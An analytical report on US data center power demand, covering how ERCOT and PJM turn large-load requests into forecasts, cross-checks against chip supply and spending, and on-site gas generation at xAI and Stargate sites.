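Contracted load can be large even under strict requirements. AEP Texas, a sister utility of AEP Ohio, reported 41 GW of contracted load additions through 2030 that comply with Senate Bill 6. Data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, make up 88% of that, or about 36 GW.

To qualify, AEP Texas's customers must prove financial capability or commitment, fund construction up front, pay for ERCOT's study, show control of the site, and disclose overlapping requests and plans for generation. Data Center Frontier considers the 41 GW a much stronger sign of development than the statewide queue. This is reasonable because a landowner with no money would struggle to meet these conditions.

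But 41 GW is still a lot. At $30 billion per gigawatt, building and equipping 36 GW of AI data centers in one utility's territory by 2030 would cost about $1.1 trillion. The real cost would be somewhat lower because the 36 GW includes cryptocurrency mines, which are cheaper. The 41 GW is also more than the roughly 31 GW in all of Texas that had met ERCOT's requirements, received approval to energize or started running by April 2026.

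A contract with the utility is separate from a place on the grid, so AEP Texas can sign contracts faster than ERCOT can approve connections. AEP notes that the timing depends on available resources. The criteria listed above don't include an exit fee like AEP Ohio's, though individual contracts may contain one. If a customer can recover most of its money when it leaves, a signed contract may be more like a reservation than a decision to build.

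Adding AEP Texas's 41 GW to the figures from Oncor and CenterPoint gives 99 GW, about a fifth of the Texas queue. This sum assumes that every AEP Texas contract qualifies for Batch Zero and leaves out the state's other utilities, but it is still a useful check on the 130 GW estimate above. Both figures suggest that Batch Zero will begin with more load than the state's record peak demand of 91 GW, even after most requests have dropped out.

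### Where the missing requests go

A developer who leaves one queue may build elsewhere. Suppose a company has requested 500 MW in each of Ohio and Pennsylvania but needs only one site. If Ohio introduces an exit fee, the company may drop that request and build in Pennsylvania. Ohio's utility no longer needs to plan for the campus, but national demand for computing hasn't changed. Adding up the declines in the state queues would therefore overstate how much planned computing has been canceled.

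Fees also favor wealthy applicants. A $25 million deposit is less than 0.2% of the $15 billion cost of a 500 MW campus, so a hyperscaler could easily pay deposits on several sites and decide later which to use. A small developer may have a better site but be unable to raise the deposit until it finds a tenant. It could withdraw its request and sell the land to a hyperscaler, which would then request the same capacity under its own name. The queue would shrink and then grow back, even though the plan to build there had not changed.

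The utility's own incentives can weaken the screen. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reported that the way utilities make their profits is complicating attempts to remove speculative projects. A utility that profits from building lines and substations may be reluctant to turn away customers who would justify more of them. Sempra expects load growth to raise Oncor's spending plan by 20% (DiGangi, 2026, *Sempra expects 20% increase to Oncor’s spending plan, driven by load growth*). The increase could be justified, but it gives Oncor a reason to be optimistic about its customers.

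Any fall in the Texas queue in 2027 will be especially hard to interpret because developers will be responding to the new study fee, the verification process, the long pause and growing public opposition, all within about a year. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know when each project withdrew, what payment or document was due at the time, and whether the developer requested power somewhere else.

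### Federal rules and Pennsylvania's law

FERC's June 2026 order on large customers could make some of these comparisons easier. If the six grid operators it covers respond by adopting formal applications with fixed deadlines, researchers could follow all the requests from one year and count how many remain after each payment. PJM's proposed one-year review of customers and generators would be a good place to start. But the order doesn't apply to ERCOT, so the largest queue would remain outside any common system.

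Pennsylvania's Load Forecast Accountability Act deals more directly with double counting. RMI reports that the act gives the state's utility commission access to contracts between utilities and their customers and promotes coordination with PJM and other states' regulators. If two utilities included the same 500 MW campus in their plans, the commission would be more likely to notice.

Under the law, the commission may find fewer duplicates among contracts than among requests, because a developer has little reason to sign two contracts with minimum bills for one campus. But it could also learn how much of each utility's forecast is not covered by contracts. If it publishes those totals, outsiders can separate the contracted load from the rest, even if customers' names stay confidential.

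## How utilities turn requests into load forecasts

Power plants and lines take years to build, so a utility has to plan for data centers before they are running, but it can't build for every request in its queue. It therefore prepares a load forecast, an estimate of peak demand in each of the next several years. Regulators and grid operators use these forecasts to decide what to build and how much generation to pay for. In making the forecast, planners count only part of the requested power, and that share can change much faster than AI companies' plans do.

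### The steps, and a 1,000 MW example

Planners start with the list of requests and drop those with too little commitment. In Texas in 2025, a project could stay on the list with either a signed contract or an "officer letter", in which a utility vouches for a load that has no contract yet. A 2023 state law required ERCOT to consider these letters, according to S&P Global (2025).

The planners then reduce the size of each remaining project, push back its start date and add it to ordinary demand:

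*forecast peak = ordinary peak + sum of (requested megawatts × share expected to appear)*

The sum includes each project only after its requested start date plus the expected delay. ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) starts with a base forecast of ordinary demand tied to the economy, adjusts it for electric vehicles, rooftop solar and large flexible loads, and then adds the contracts and officer letters. According to *July 2026 Update to WMS* (Hanson, Lackey and Warnken, 2026), ERCOT's latest base forecast uses 2022 weather.

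Suppose a data center has a contract for 1,000 MW starting on April 1, 2028. ERCOT's 2025 method pushed back the start date of every new large load by 180 days and counted every new data center at 49.8% of its request. The data center would count as 498 MW from late September 2028. Texas demand usually peaks in summer, so the data center would miss the 2028 peak and first appear in the peak forecast for 2029.

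ERCOT's *Long-Term Load Forecast* (2025) made a further cut for projects with only an officer letter, counting 55.4% of the load left after the first cut. A 1,000 MW data center with only a letter therefore counted as 276 MW.

ERCOT also made a second version for planning transmission lines, described in its *2025 RTP Load Update* (2025). This version left out the delay and counted contracts in full. The table shows how many megawatts each version counted for a 1,000 MW request.

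| 1,000 MW request due April 2028 | General forecast, from late September | Transmission planning, from April |
|---|---|---|
| Data center with a contract | 498 | 1,000 |
| Data center with an officer letter | 276 | 276 |
| Factory with a contract | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Factory with an officer letter | 554 | 554 |

The same contract can therefore count as 498 MW in one official forecast and 1,000 MW in another. The higher number is defensible for transmission planning, because a utility that has signed a contract needs the line to be ready if the customer draws the full 1,000 MW.

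In June 2025, ERCOT cut its load forecast for 2031 from 218 GW to 150 GW. S&P Global reported that Courtney Hjaltman, a Texas utility commissioner, had tried applying the discounts to ERCOT's numbers and got different results. "I want to see your work," she told ERCOT's vice president for planning. The commission still approved the change for one year.

### Where ERCOT's discounts came from

ERCOT based the discounts on a back-test that compared requests from large loads due to start between 2022 and 2024 with what later appeared. ERCOT's *Long-Term Load Forecast Update (2025-2031) and Methodology Changes* (2025) reports that these loads started about 220 days late on average, and that the data centers among them reached 49.8% of the load they had requested. The 55.4% for officer letters is the share of load from projects due in 2024 that was in service by February 2025.

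RMI calculates that the adjusted forecast for 2030 included 37% of all the load requested for that year, about what we'd expect from the individual discounts. Utilities had submitted 78 GW of data center growth for 2030, up from 30 GW a year earlier, and 55 GW of additional data center load was based on officer letters. If that 55 GW is all part of the 78 GW, the two discounts leave about 27 GW, or 34%. Factories and other loads were cut less, which would raise the overall share slightly.

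The back-test is the best evidence in this section because it compares requests with real electricity use, but its officer-letter figure may not separate late projects from failed ones. By February 2025, some of the projects due in 2024 were only two or three months past their start dates. If the due dates were spread evenly over the year and every project started at full size exactly 220 days late, only those due before about July, roughly half, would have been running by February. The delay alone could therefore produce a figure close to 55.4%, even if no project failed. ERCOT also applied the 180-day delay, so it may have counted the same lateness twice. Most of those late projects would be running by 2030, so a permanent 55.4% discount would be too harsh.

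The 49.8% figure for data centers has a milder version of the same problem. A campus that draws half its requested load may have asked for too much, or it may still be installing machines, in which case more computing capacity is coming. Even a finished campus seldom draws all the power its connection allows.

The discounts may also be too lenient. Projects due in 2022–2024 must have applied before the Texas queue grew from tens of gigawatts to hundreds. If the newer requests are more speculative, a smaller share of them will turn into actual load, and a back-test on the older projects can't detect that.

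A more recent comparison gives a similar number. By May 2026, ERCOT (2026) had approved 9,062 MW of large loads to energize, and their individual peaks that month added up to 4,145 MW, or 46% of the approved amount. This figure leaves out projects that failed before approval, as does the 65% for April, which used each site's highest peak to date.

### What ERCOT did in 2026

In April 2026 ERCOT published a preliminary forecast that did not apply the 2025 discounts. It put peak demand at 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032, four times the state's record. Utility Dive reported that state lawmakers had directed ERCOT to include the utilities' large-load figures. ERCOT's chief executive said the forecast was probably too high, and ERCOT described it as a snapshot for planning, not a prediction of what developers would build.

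Actual demand in May 2026 was close to its level a year earlier. According to ERCOT, the peak was 77.8 GW, slightly below the May 2025 peak, and total generation rose 1.6%. One month is weak evidence because the weather varies, but Texas would have to add about 187 GW to its record peak within three years to reach the 2029 figure.

In May, ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) gave the state commission two ways to lower the forecast. ERCOT could run a new back-test to measure how many of the computing loads that utilities had reported in 2025 as due by March 1, 2026, had energized, or it could use the large-load figure from the Batch Zero study. ERCOT recommended Batch Zero because the study would lead to a plan for building lines and because the industry had examined its entry criteria more closely. On June 18 the commission agreed and told ERCOT to use only the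 base load, which consists of the most advanced projects in the batch.

Vegas gave Texas legislators the preliminary size of each group in August.

| Batch Zero status, July 28, 2026 | Projects | GW |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 |
| Eligible, class undecided | 49 | 25 |
| Eligible for study only | 127 | 114 |
| Excluded, missing grid model | 47 | 20 |
| Excluded, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 |

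The eligible projects total about 205 GW, well above the previous section's rough estimate of 130 GW. That estimate assumed every project was about as large as a base-load project, but the ones eligible for study average about 900 MW.

Using the base load would add 65 GW to ordinary demand, or 90 GW if every undecided project qualified. On top of the record peak of 91 GW, that gives 156–181 GW, less than half of the April figure for 2032. (The sum counts some running data centers twice and ignores growth in ordinary demand, so it is only a rough guide.)

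The new method replaces a discount with a threshold. A 1,000 MW base-load campus presumably counts as 1,000 MW, although the last back-test found that data centers reached only half their requests. A 1,000 MW campus that still needs study counts as zero, although it may well get built. The first error would overstate load and the second would understate it, but they would not necessarily cancel. The forecast would be about right if the 65 GW of base load reached only half its requested size and a third of the 114 GW eligible for study were eventually built in full.

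The threshold is still very useful for inferring demand for computing. ERCOT (2026) lists the confirmations it is checking for base-load projects. For some projects, these include orders for equipment with long delivery times, a binding construction contract and a customer who will use the power.

Small technical problems can move a large campus in or out of the forecast. By August, ERCOT had reviewed 290 grid models that developers had submitted, and only about 18% were acceptable on first review. Developers had 24 days to fix a faulty model or lose their place.

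ERCOT had planned to finish the adjusted forecast in mid-August, but after Governor Abbott's audit delayed Batch Zero, ERCOT recommended holding back the forecast until the base load was settled.

The method will change again after this year. Under a commission rule that took effect in March 2026, forecasts will then count only large loads with a signed interconnection agreement that meets new state standards, according to ERCOT (2026). AEP Texas alone has reported 41 GW of contracts that comply with Senate Bill 6. The next forecast could rise sharply if many such agreements qualify, even without any change in AI companies' plans.

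### PJM's load adjustments

PJM also starts with ordinary demand and adds large customers, but it relies on the region's utilities to report them. Each utility submits a "large load adjustment", the extra demand it expects beyond what PJM's own model predicts.

For its 2026 forecast, PJM began tying these adjustments to commitments. According to RMI, a project due in less than three years needs a firm commitment to be counted, such as an obligation to take electric service or a commitment to build. A later project must show progress, such as control of the site or money put down, or its load is discounted for uncertainty. So a 1,000 MW campus due in two years with only a land option should be left out, while the same campus due in five years could still count, perhaps in part.

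The near years of the forecast are more informative than the later ones because a stricter test applies to them. A campus can drop out of the forecast as its start date approaches simply because it now faces that test.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Large Load Adjustments for the 2026 Load Forecast* (October 2025) compiled the very large requests that PJM had to screen. The office represents the state's utility customers, who would pay for any overbuilding.

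| Year | Adjustments in PJM's 2025 forecast | Utilities' requests for the 2026 forecast | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 19.3 GW | 32.4 GW | 68% |
| 2030 | 32.8 GW | 60.1 GW | 83% |
| 2032 | 48.5 GW | 81.5 GW | 68% |

PJM's normal summer peak is about 161 GW, so the utilities were asking it to plan for growth of more than a third by 2030. The office complained that each utility used its own standard for deciding which data centers to include, and that outsiders often couldn't find out what it was.

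The table uses the figures that utilities called "demand", which came to 60 GW in 2030. They also reported "capacity", which came to 86 GW that year. Comparing one year's demand with the next year's capacity would show growth that isn't there.

### Estimates that don't start from requests

Analysts can also estimate data center demand from the supply of chips, the money available or the amount of computing that customers will want. These methods avoid counting duplicate requests, because a company can't install the same chip in both Ohio and Texas. But they give little information about where the load will appear, and they depend on guesses about chip production and efficiency.

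Grid Strategies, a power-sector consulting firm, has compared the two approaches. US utilities' forecasts add up to 166 GW of growth in national peak demand from all causes by 2030. According to RMI, Grid Strategies estimates that these forecasts may overstate data center growth by 25 GW. That is 15% of the total growth and a larger share of the data center growth, but most of the total increase would remain without it.

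Two national estimates of data-center growth are lower than the 60 GW that PJM's utilities alone were asking for. The Maryland office cites a 2025 US Department of Energy estimate that data centers would add 50 GW across the country by 2030, about 15 GW of it in PJM, and a 2024 Goldman Sachs estimate of 47 GW nationally.

EPRI's 2026 outlook and the International Energy Agency (IEA) forecast annual electricity use rather than peak demand. EPRI expects data centers to use 9–17% of US electricity in 2030. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centers worldwide will use 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh, a million megawatt-hours each) in 2030, up from about 485 TWh in 2025.

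We can compare these figures by dividing each by the 8,760 hours in a year to get average power. For the EPRI row, we assume total US electricity use of 4,500 TWh in 2030.

| Estimate | Region | Original figure for 2030 | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI, total use | US | 9–17% of electricity | 46–87 GW |
| IEA, total use | World | 1,000 TWh | 114 GW |
| IEA, growth since 2025 | World | About 515 TWh | 59 GW |
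| PJM utilities' requests, growth since 2025 | PJM | 60 GW at peak | 48 GW, if average use is 80% of peak |

The last two rows are very hard to reconcile. On these assumptions, PJM's utilities were asking it to prepare for about four-fifths of the data center growth that the IEA expects worldwide. The IEA's forecast could be too low, but it would have to be much too low for the two rows to be consistent.

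The low end of EPRI's range also fits the IEA's total much better than the high end. At 9% of US electricity, US data centers would use about 405 TWh, or 41% of the world total for data centers. At 17%, they would use 765 TWh, leaving only 235 TWh for the rest of the world.

In 2025, London Economics International checked data center load forecasts against chip supply. It added up the forecasts of grid operators and utilities covering much of the United States, then divided the total by its estimate of the electricity each AI chip would need. It compared the number of chips this implied with a projection of the world's chip production.

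For the forecasts to come true, the United States would need 90% of the world's new AI chips from 2025 through 2030. London Economics International considered this unrealistic because the country accounts for less than half of global demand. With a 50% share, the United States would get enough chips for only about 56% of the forecast growth.

The result depends heavily on how fast chip production grows. If factories made 50% more chips than London Economics International projected, the US would need 60% of the new supply instead of 90%. Fewer chips would also be needed to reach a given load if each drew more power. But the forecasts in the test didn't cover the whole country, and adding the missing regions would make the shortage worse. The test is good evidence that the forecasts were too high in 2025, but it is a poor way to calculate the excess.

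### Would PJM's growth cost a trillion dollars?

The Maryland office also checked PJM's requests against the money needed to build the data centers. At $30 billion per gigawatt, the 32 GW requested by 2028 would cost $960 billion. (The letter says more than $1 trillion, apparently because the comments attached to it use 35 GW at one point.)

The US spent an estimated $212 billion on AI data center infrastructure in 2024, and Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and OpenAI were reportedly on track to spend $325 billion in 2025. Three years of spending at the 2025 rate would pay for about 32.5 GW of data center capacity. For PJM's load forecast to be met, nearly all of that money would have to be spent in PJM's region, which has about a fifth of the country's population and economic activity.

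Spending has risen since then, and RMI noted in 2026 that data center operators were still increasing their investment plans. The table shows how much the higher spending rate could help if it lasted from 2026 through 2028.

| US spending per year | Capacity built in three years | Share PJM would need for 32 GW |
|---|---|---|
| $325 billion (2025 rate) | 32.5 GW | 98% |
| $650 billion (twice that) | 65 GW | 49% |
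| $975 billion (three times that) | 97.5 GW | 33% |

A fifth is probably too low a share for PJM, which includes the large cluster of data centers in Northern Virginia. The Department of Energy estimated that PJM would account for about 30% of national growth. At that share, the 32 GW would require national spending of a little over $1 trillion a year. At the 2025 spending rate, this check came close to ruling out PJM's requests. At twice that rate, the requests still look too high, but not absurdly so.

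About two-thirds of the $30 billion per gigawatt is for computing hardware, and a data center for ordinary cloud services may need much less of it, so the total cost could be lower. It could also be higher, because the 32 GW is the utilities' figure for demand rather than capacity. If capacity exceeds demand in 2028 by the same ratio as in the 2030 requests, companies would have to build about 46 GW, at a cost of nearly $1.4 trillion.

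Money is only one limit. A May 2026 JP Morgan analysis cited by RMI found that more than 60% of the data center capacity planned for 2027 was not yet under construction.

### Who gains from a high forecast

Utilities profit from what they build, so a high forecast can benefit their shareholders. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion on a substation and a gas plant for new data centers, half of it shareholders' money, and the regulator allows a 10% return on that half. Shareholders earn about $50 million in the first year. If the data centers never arrive, the regulator may still let the utility charge its other customers for the investment. London Economics International argues that utilities therefore have little reason to be skeptical of requests. The Maryland office makes the same point about the transmission owners who send PJM their load adjustments.

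Utilities have an incentive to overestimate demand, but we can't infer from it how large the bias is. They also risk having to absorb the cost of unneeded plants, and a utility that has overestimated once will face harder questions the next time. The Maryland office has its own interests because it represents customers who want lower bills.

Utilities can also reply that cautious forecasts have missed real growth. Before 2021, Georgia Power connected about 100 MW of large projects a year, according to RMI. A planner who extended that rate for five years would have expected 500 MW, less than half the load of one campus the size of Abilene. Demand had grown slowly for decades, so models fitted to past data could not have predicted customers this large. If a low forecast left the region short of power, the utility would get much of the blame.

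The Texas back-test is compatible with both arguments. A planner who ignored the data centers would have been wrong, because they arrived, but they came late and at half the expected size.

### Why capacity prices don't confirm the forecast

In PJM's capacity market, an auction sets the price PJM pays power plants to be available at times of peak demand. PJM decides how much capacity to buy largely from its own load forecast, so high prices don't independently confirm that the forecast demand will appear. The Maryland office warned that including the utilities' adjustments in the forecast would raise the cost of the next auction, whether or not the data centers were ever built.

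Suppose PJM needs 160 GW of capacity and the price is $100 per megawatt per day, or about $5.8 billion a year. The forecast then adds 5 GW of data centers. New plants take years to build, so PJM has to accept more expensive offers, and the price rises to $150. Customers now pay about $9 billion a year, an increase of more than half, before the new data centers use any power. These prices are invented, but a higher forecast can raise actual bills in the same way.

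A higher capacity price means that capacity is scarce relative to the forecast, but the forecast could still be wrong. The forecast already includes the data-center requests, so treating the price as separate evidence of AI demand would count those requests twice. Metered demand is a better test because it doesn't depend on the forecast, but it is available only after the campus is running.

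## On-site generation and interruptible grid connections

Load queues can leave out campuses that are already running, as well as include many that nobody will build. A company with its own power plant may never ask a utility for power, or may ask only after its computers have started. By mid-2026 xAI, now part of SpaceX, was running about 1.5 GW of its own gas turbines near Memphis, more than the Abilene campus needs at full size. A customer can also shorten its wait for a grid connection by letting the grid operator cut its power when demand is high, and forecasts of peak demand may then leave out part of its load.

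### What it takes to run a campus on gas

Most on-site plants burn natural gas in turbines or in reciprocating engines, which work like very large truck engines. Others use fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction, without burning it. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that utilities want the same turbines and that the first open delivery slots are now past 2030. ("Behind the meter" means on the customer's side of the utility's meter.) The analysis covers the obstacles in detail, though its publisher, the research firm SemiAnalysis, sells data to this industry and is optimistic about it.

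An on-site gas plant needs a pipeline and a contract for guaranteed delivery of gas. The Nexus Hubbard campus has contracted for 150 million cubic feet a day, enough for about 750 MW of engines. At that ratio, a 500 MW campus at full load needs 100 million cubic feet a day.

An on-site gas plant also needs an air permit. Regulators calculate how many tons of each pollutant the plant would emit if it ran at full power all year. If the total for any pollutant reaches 250 tons, a typical gas plant without a steam turbine has to go through a long federal "major source" review. The threshold is lower where the air is already polluted. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that 250 MW of equipment with good pollution controls would emit about 241 tons of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog. A 500 MW plant would emit twice that, so its developer would have to accept the review, promise to run the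 plant less, or switch to a cleaner technology such as fuel cells.

Without a grid connection, the campus also has to supply its own backup power during breakdowns and maintenance. Suppose a 500 MW campus buys 50 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time, independently of the others.

| Turbines | Installed capacity | Time with 500 MW available | Hours short per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 MW | 60% | 3,500 |
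| 11 | 550 MW | 90% | 890 |
| 12 | 600 MW | 98% | 170 |
| 13 | 650 MW | 99.7% | 27 |
| 14 | 700 MW | 99.96% | 4 |

Holbrook and colleagues have seen projects plan for 99% or 99.9% uptime without the grid. In this example, reaching 99.9% takes 14 turbines, so a permit for 700 MW of generation may correspond to a data center of only 500 MW. Real plants can be less reliable than the table shows because one fault can stop every unit. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reported that the turbines at a small off-grid data center in Virginia were out for 24 hours in July 2026, and the site ran on diesel generators.

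AI computing is also hard for a small power plant to supply, because thousands of chips can start and stop working at the same time. At Colossus 1, xAI's first Memphis data center, demand jumped by 10–20 MW several times a second. xAI installed 150 MW of batteries to deal with this.

### Speed and cost

Connecting a data center to the grid can take as long as seven years, according to the February 2026 edition of Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*. On-site power can be available much sooner. An xAI affiliate bought a former power plant site in Southaven, Mississippi, in July 2025 and had turbines running there in August. Few developers could match that speed, because the turbines came on trailers and started without an air permit. A year or so is probably more typical. Two 200 MW plants that the pipeline company Williams is building for Meta in Ohio were nearly complete about a year after construction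 began, according to Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase*.

On-site power usually costs more than grid power, although a rough calculation suggests the difference depends mostly on how long the plant stays in use. Holbrook and colleagues put the cost of an off-grid plant at about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power. With a PUE of 1.3 and average use of 80%, a campus with 1 GW of IT power consumes 9.1 million MWh a year. The table assumes 8% interest and $30 per MWh for gas, and excludes maintenance.

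| Years in use | Plant cost per MWh | Plant and gas per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $56 | $86 |
| 5, then no resale value | $137 | $167 |

Delivered grid power cost $80 per MWh in the earlier example of a nuclear contract. Power from an on-site plant costs close to that if the plant runs for 20 years, but about twice as much if it runs for only five years, until the grid connection arrives.

Even the five-year plant, which costs about $800 million a year extra, can be worth building. Thomas's *Bypassing the Grid*, the mid-2026 Cleanview report, estimates that an AI data center can bring in $10–12 billion per gigawatt each year, so the extra cost is at most about 8% of revenue. Holbrook and colleagues use $100 billion, apparently because they count what an AI company earns from selling access to its models. On either figure, the revenue lost in a year without power is far greater than the plant's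 extra annual cost.

### xAI's turbines near Memphis

xAI built Colossus 1 in a few months with mobile gas turbines and later connected it to the grid. Its second data center, Colossus 2, is in Memphis, Tennessee, but the Southaven plant that powers it is just across the Mississippi border. Mississippi's environmental regulator therefore handled the air permit instead of the Tennessee county that had permitted the Colossus 1 turbines.

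In July 2025 the Mississippi regulator told xAI that it needed no permit for its first turbines because they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. xAI started with 18 turbines and added more without notifying the state in advance, according to *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026). In a federal lawsuit filed in April 2026, the NAACP (2026) counted 27 turbines by the end of 2025. It estimates their capacity at 495 MW or more and their potential emissions at about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the major-source threshold.

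Meanwhile, xAI had applied to build a permanent plant. Mississippi issued the air permit on March 10, 2026 (Wittenberg, 2026, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*). The permit covers 41 turbines with a total capacity of 1.2 GW. The number of temporary turbines kept growing, to 46 in early May and 69 in July. The May figure came from emails that environmental lawyers obtained through a public records request (Taft, 2026, *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit*).

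On July 30 the state set a schedule for retiring all 69. It let 13 of the temporary turbines run past their original 12-month limit because supply problems had delayed the permanent ones. The last must stop by July 14, 2027. xAI had shut off 11 by the end of August, according to SuperTalk Mississippi's *SpaceXAI shuts off 11 temporary turbines powering Southaven data center* (2026). In early November, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* reported that xAI was using eight turbines that had permits.

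On October 30, a federal judge refused to dismiss the NAACP's case and ruled that the trailer-mounted turbines are not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The NAACP wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. The permanent plant has a stronger legal position because Mississippi's permit board upheld its permit after a hearing on November 9–10 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

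The exemption matters to anyone tracking AI computing because, at the end of 2025, a plant of about 500 MW was powering one of the world's largest AI data centers without an air permit. The plant's size is also weak evidence of xAI's own training plans because, according to Axios, xAI sells computing from Colossus 1 to Anthropic and from Colossus 2 to Google.

### OpenAI's Stargate sites

In April 2026 Epoch AI found that at least three of OpenAI's seven US Stargate sites would use on-site gas.

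| Site | Planned facility power | Power source |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Mostly on-site, type unknown |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Grid |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Grid |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Probably grid |

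Stargate's two largest sites, in Shackelford County and Doña Ana County, have no grid supply listed, so a search limited to load queues could miss both. Together they account for 4.2 GW, more than 40% of the planned total.

The Doña Ana campus, known as Project Jupiter, is an example of how a developer can avoid the grid and still wait years for power. In November 2025 the developer applied for permits for two gas plants, each designed to stay just under the 250-ton threshold. One plant's equipment could emit 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the developer requested a cap of 248.9. State officials objected that nobody could enforce a limit so close to the threshold. The developer lowered both caps to 245 tons, but after about 7,155 public comments it withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

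New Mexico's supreme court then paused the new permit process in August 2026, and in September it refused to lift the pause. The state's top land official rejected the gas pipeline in July, and in August the pipeline company postponed the pipeline's opening from that month to February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and the full 2.45 GW of generation in mid-2028, more than two and a half years after the first application.

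### Which campuses appear in ERCOT's count

A campus with its own power plant can stay off the grid permanently, connect later, or connect from the start and keep its generators as backup. These choices affect the load queue very differently. The table compares them for a 1,000 MW campus in Texas and adds a fourth case, in which the grid supplies only part of the campus's power.

| Arrangement | Megawatts in ERCOT's load queue |
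|---|---|
| Never connected | 0 |
| Connected later | 0 until the developer files a request, then up to 1,000 |
| Connected, with its own plant as backup | 1,000 |
| Mostly self-supplied, with a 250 MW limit on grid power | 250 to 1,000, depending on what the request states |

ERCOT says that sites with no grid connection generally fall outside its process, although they may have to register with the state utility commission.

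If a campus generates its own power before connecting to the grid, its connection date may be misleading about when its computers started running. According to Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, the developer Vantage has run a data center in Virginia entirely on eight gas turbines since September 2025 and plans to connect it to the grid eventually. If a utility lists that site as future load, the electricity demand is new to the grid, but the computers have been running for more than a year.

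The fourth arrangement is the hardest to interpret. Holbrook and colleagues describe a 1,000 MW data center with 1,200 MW of generators and permission to draw at most 250 MW from the grid. Texas rules allow a large customer to reduce the grid capacity it needs in this way. If its request lists only the 250 MW, it omits three-quarters of the data center's power demand. ERCOT's public totals don't show how many requests omit demand in this way.

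### Connecting sooner by accepting cuts

A customer with an ordinary, or "firm," connection expects power at all hours. A customer with an interruptible connection agrees to use less when the grid is short of power or a line is overloaded. This customer can connect before some grid upgrades are finished, because the grid doesn't have to serve its full load at the busiest times. During a cut, an AI company could pause a training run, move work to another site, or start its own generators.

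In *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study, Norris, Profeta and colleagues (2025) estimated how much new load the existing US power system could accept if that load could be interrupted. They added a constant load to the hourly demand of 22 grid areas, which account for 95% of US peak demand, and cut it whenever the total would exceed the peak that planners had prepared for.

| Share of the new load's annual energy lost | Equivalent hours at full power | US | ERCOT | Southwest Power Pool |
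|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 | 76 GW | 6.5 GW | 7.7 GW |
| 0.5% | 44 | 98 GW | 10.0 GW | 9.7 GW |
| 1% | 88 | 126 GW | 14.7 GW | 12.0 GW |

At the 0.5% level, the average cut would last 2.1 hours, and at least half of the new load could keep running in nearly 90% of the affected hours.

The main weakness of the estimate is that it ignores transmission limits. Texas may have room for 10 GW in total while the line to a particular campus is full. ERCOT's version of interruptible connection, part of the Batch Zero rules, addresses this problem by allowing a large customer to connect if it lets ERCOT cut its power when local transmission is constrained. The Southwest Power Pool's non-firm service, approved in 2026, similarly offers an earlier connection in exchange for less certain supply. Neither is likely to clear the backlog. Even the 14.7 GW in the last row is only 3% of the 474 GW Texas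 queue, though it is more than twice the 5.9 GW of large load that had appeared in Texas by April.

Texas also attaches conditions when a data center takes power from an existing plant. In May 2026 the state commission approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data center in Freestone County. Data centers with such approvals must cut their power use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of an ERCOT instruction, so that the plant can send its full output to the grid.

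Interruptible customers still file connection requests, so the load queue includes them. A forecast of peak demand is more likely to undercount their power use. If a 500 MW campus has 300 MW of firm service and 200 MW that ERCOT can cut, a planner may reasonably count 300 MW at the peak, even though the computers use up to 500 MW for almost the whole year.

### On-site capacity, planned and running

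Cleanview's mid-2026 count is the most useful public one for the United States because it separates projects by status. Cleanview found 59 data centers with plans for about 90 GW of on-site generation, up from 46 data centers and 56 GW in February.

| Status, mid-2026 | Share | Approximate capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Running | 2.2% | 2 GW |
| Under construction | 1.2% | 1 GW |
| Permitted | 36% | 32 GW |
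| Announced or in early planning | 60% | 54 GW |

xAI had three-quarters of the running capacity. At the other extreme, the developer Fermi America describes its Texas campus as under construction, but Cleanview's satellite images showed no noticeable activity for months, and Fermi had no tenant.

Other tallies differ considerably. Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reports that BloombergNEF counted 2 GW of on-site gas power running worldwide in March and 114 GW planned, including 7.5 GW under construction. SemiAnalysis tracks 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site AI power. The risk analysis firm Occam Edge counts only 12 projects, totaling 10.6 GW, that would use on-site power as their main supply. Orders are stronger evidence than announcements, but SemiAnalysis notes that some buyers have put down deposits on turbines without a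 data center to use them.

Air permits are probably the best place to start looking for these projects, because they often list each turbine's model and capacity. Cleanview combined the permits with company and utility filings, then checked construction in satellite images. But a permit can be as cheap as a connection request. One Texas applicant paid $900 for a permit for 560 MW of fuel cells and received it in under four weeks.

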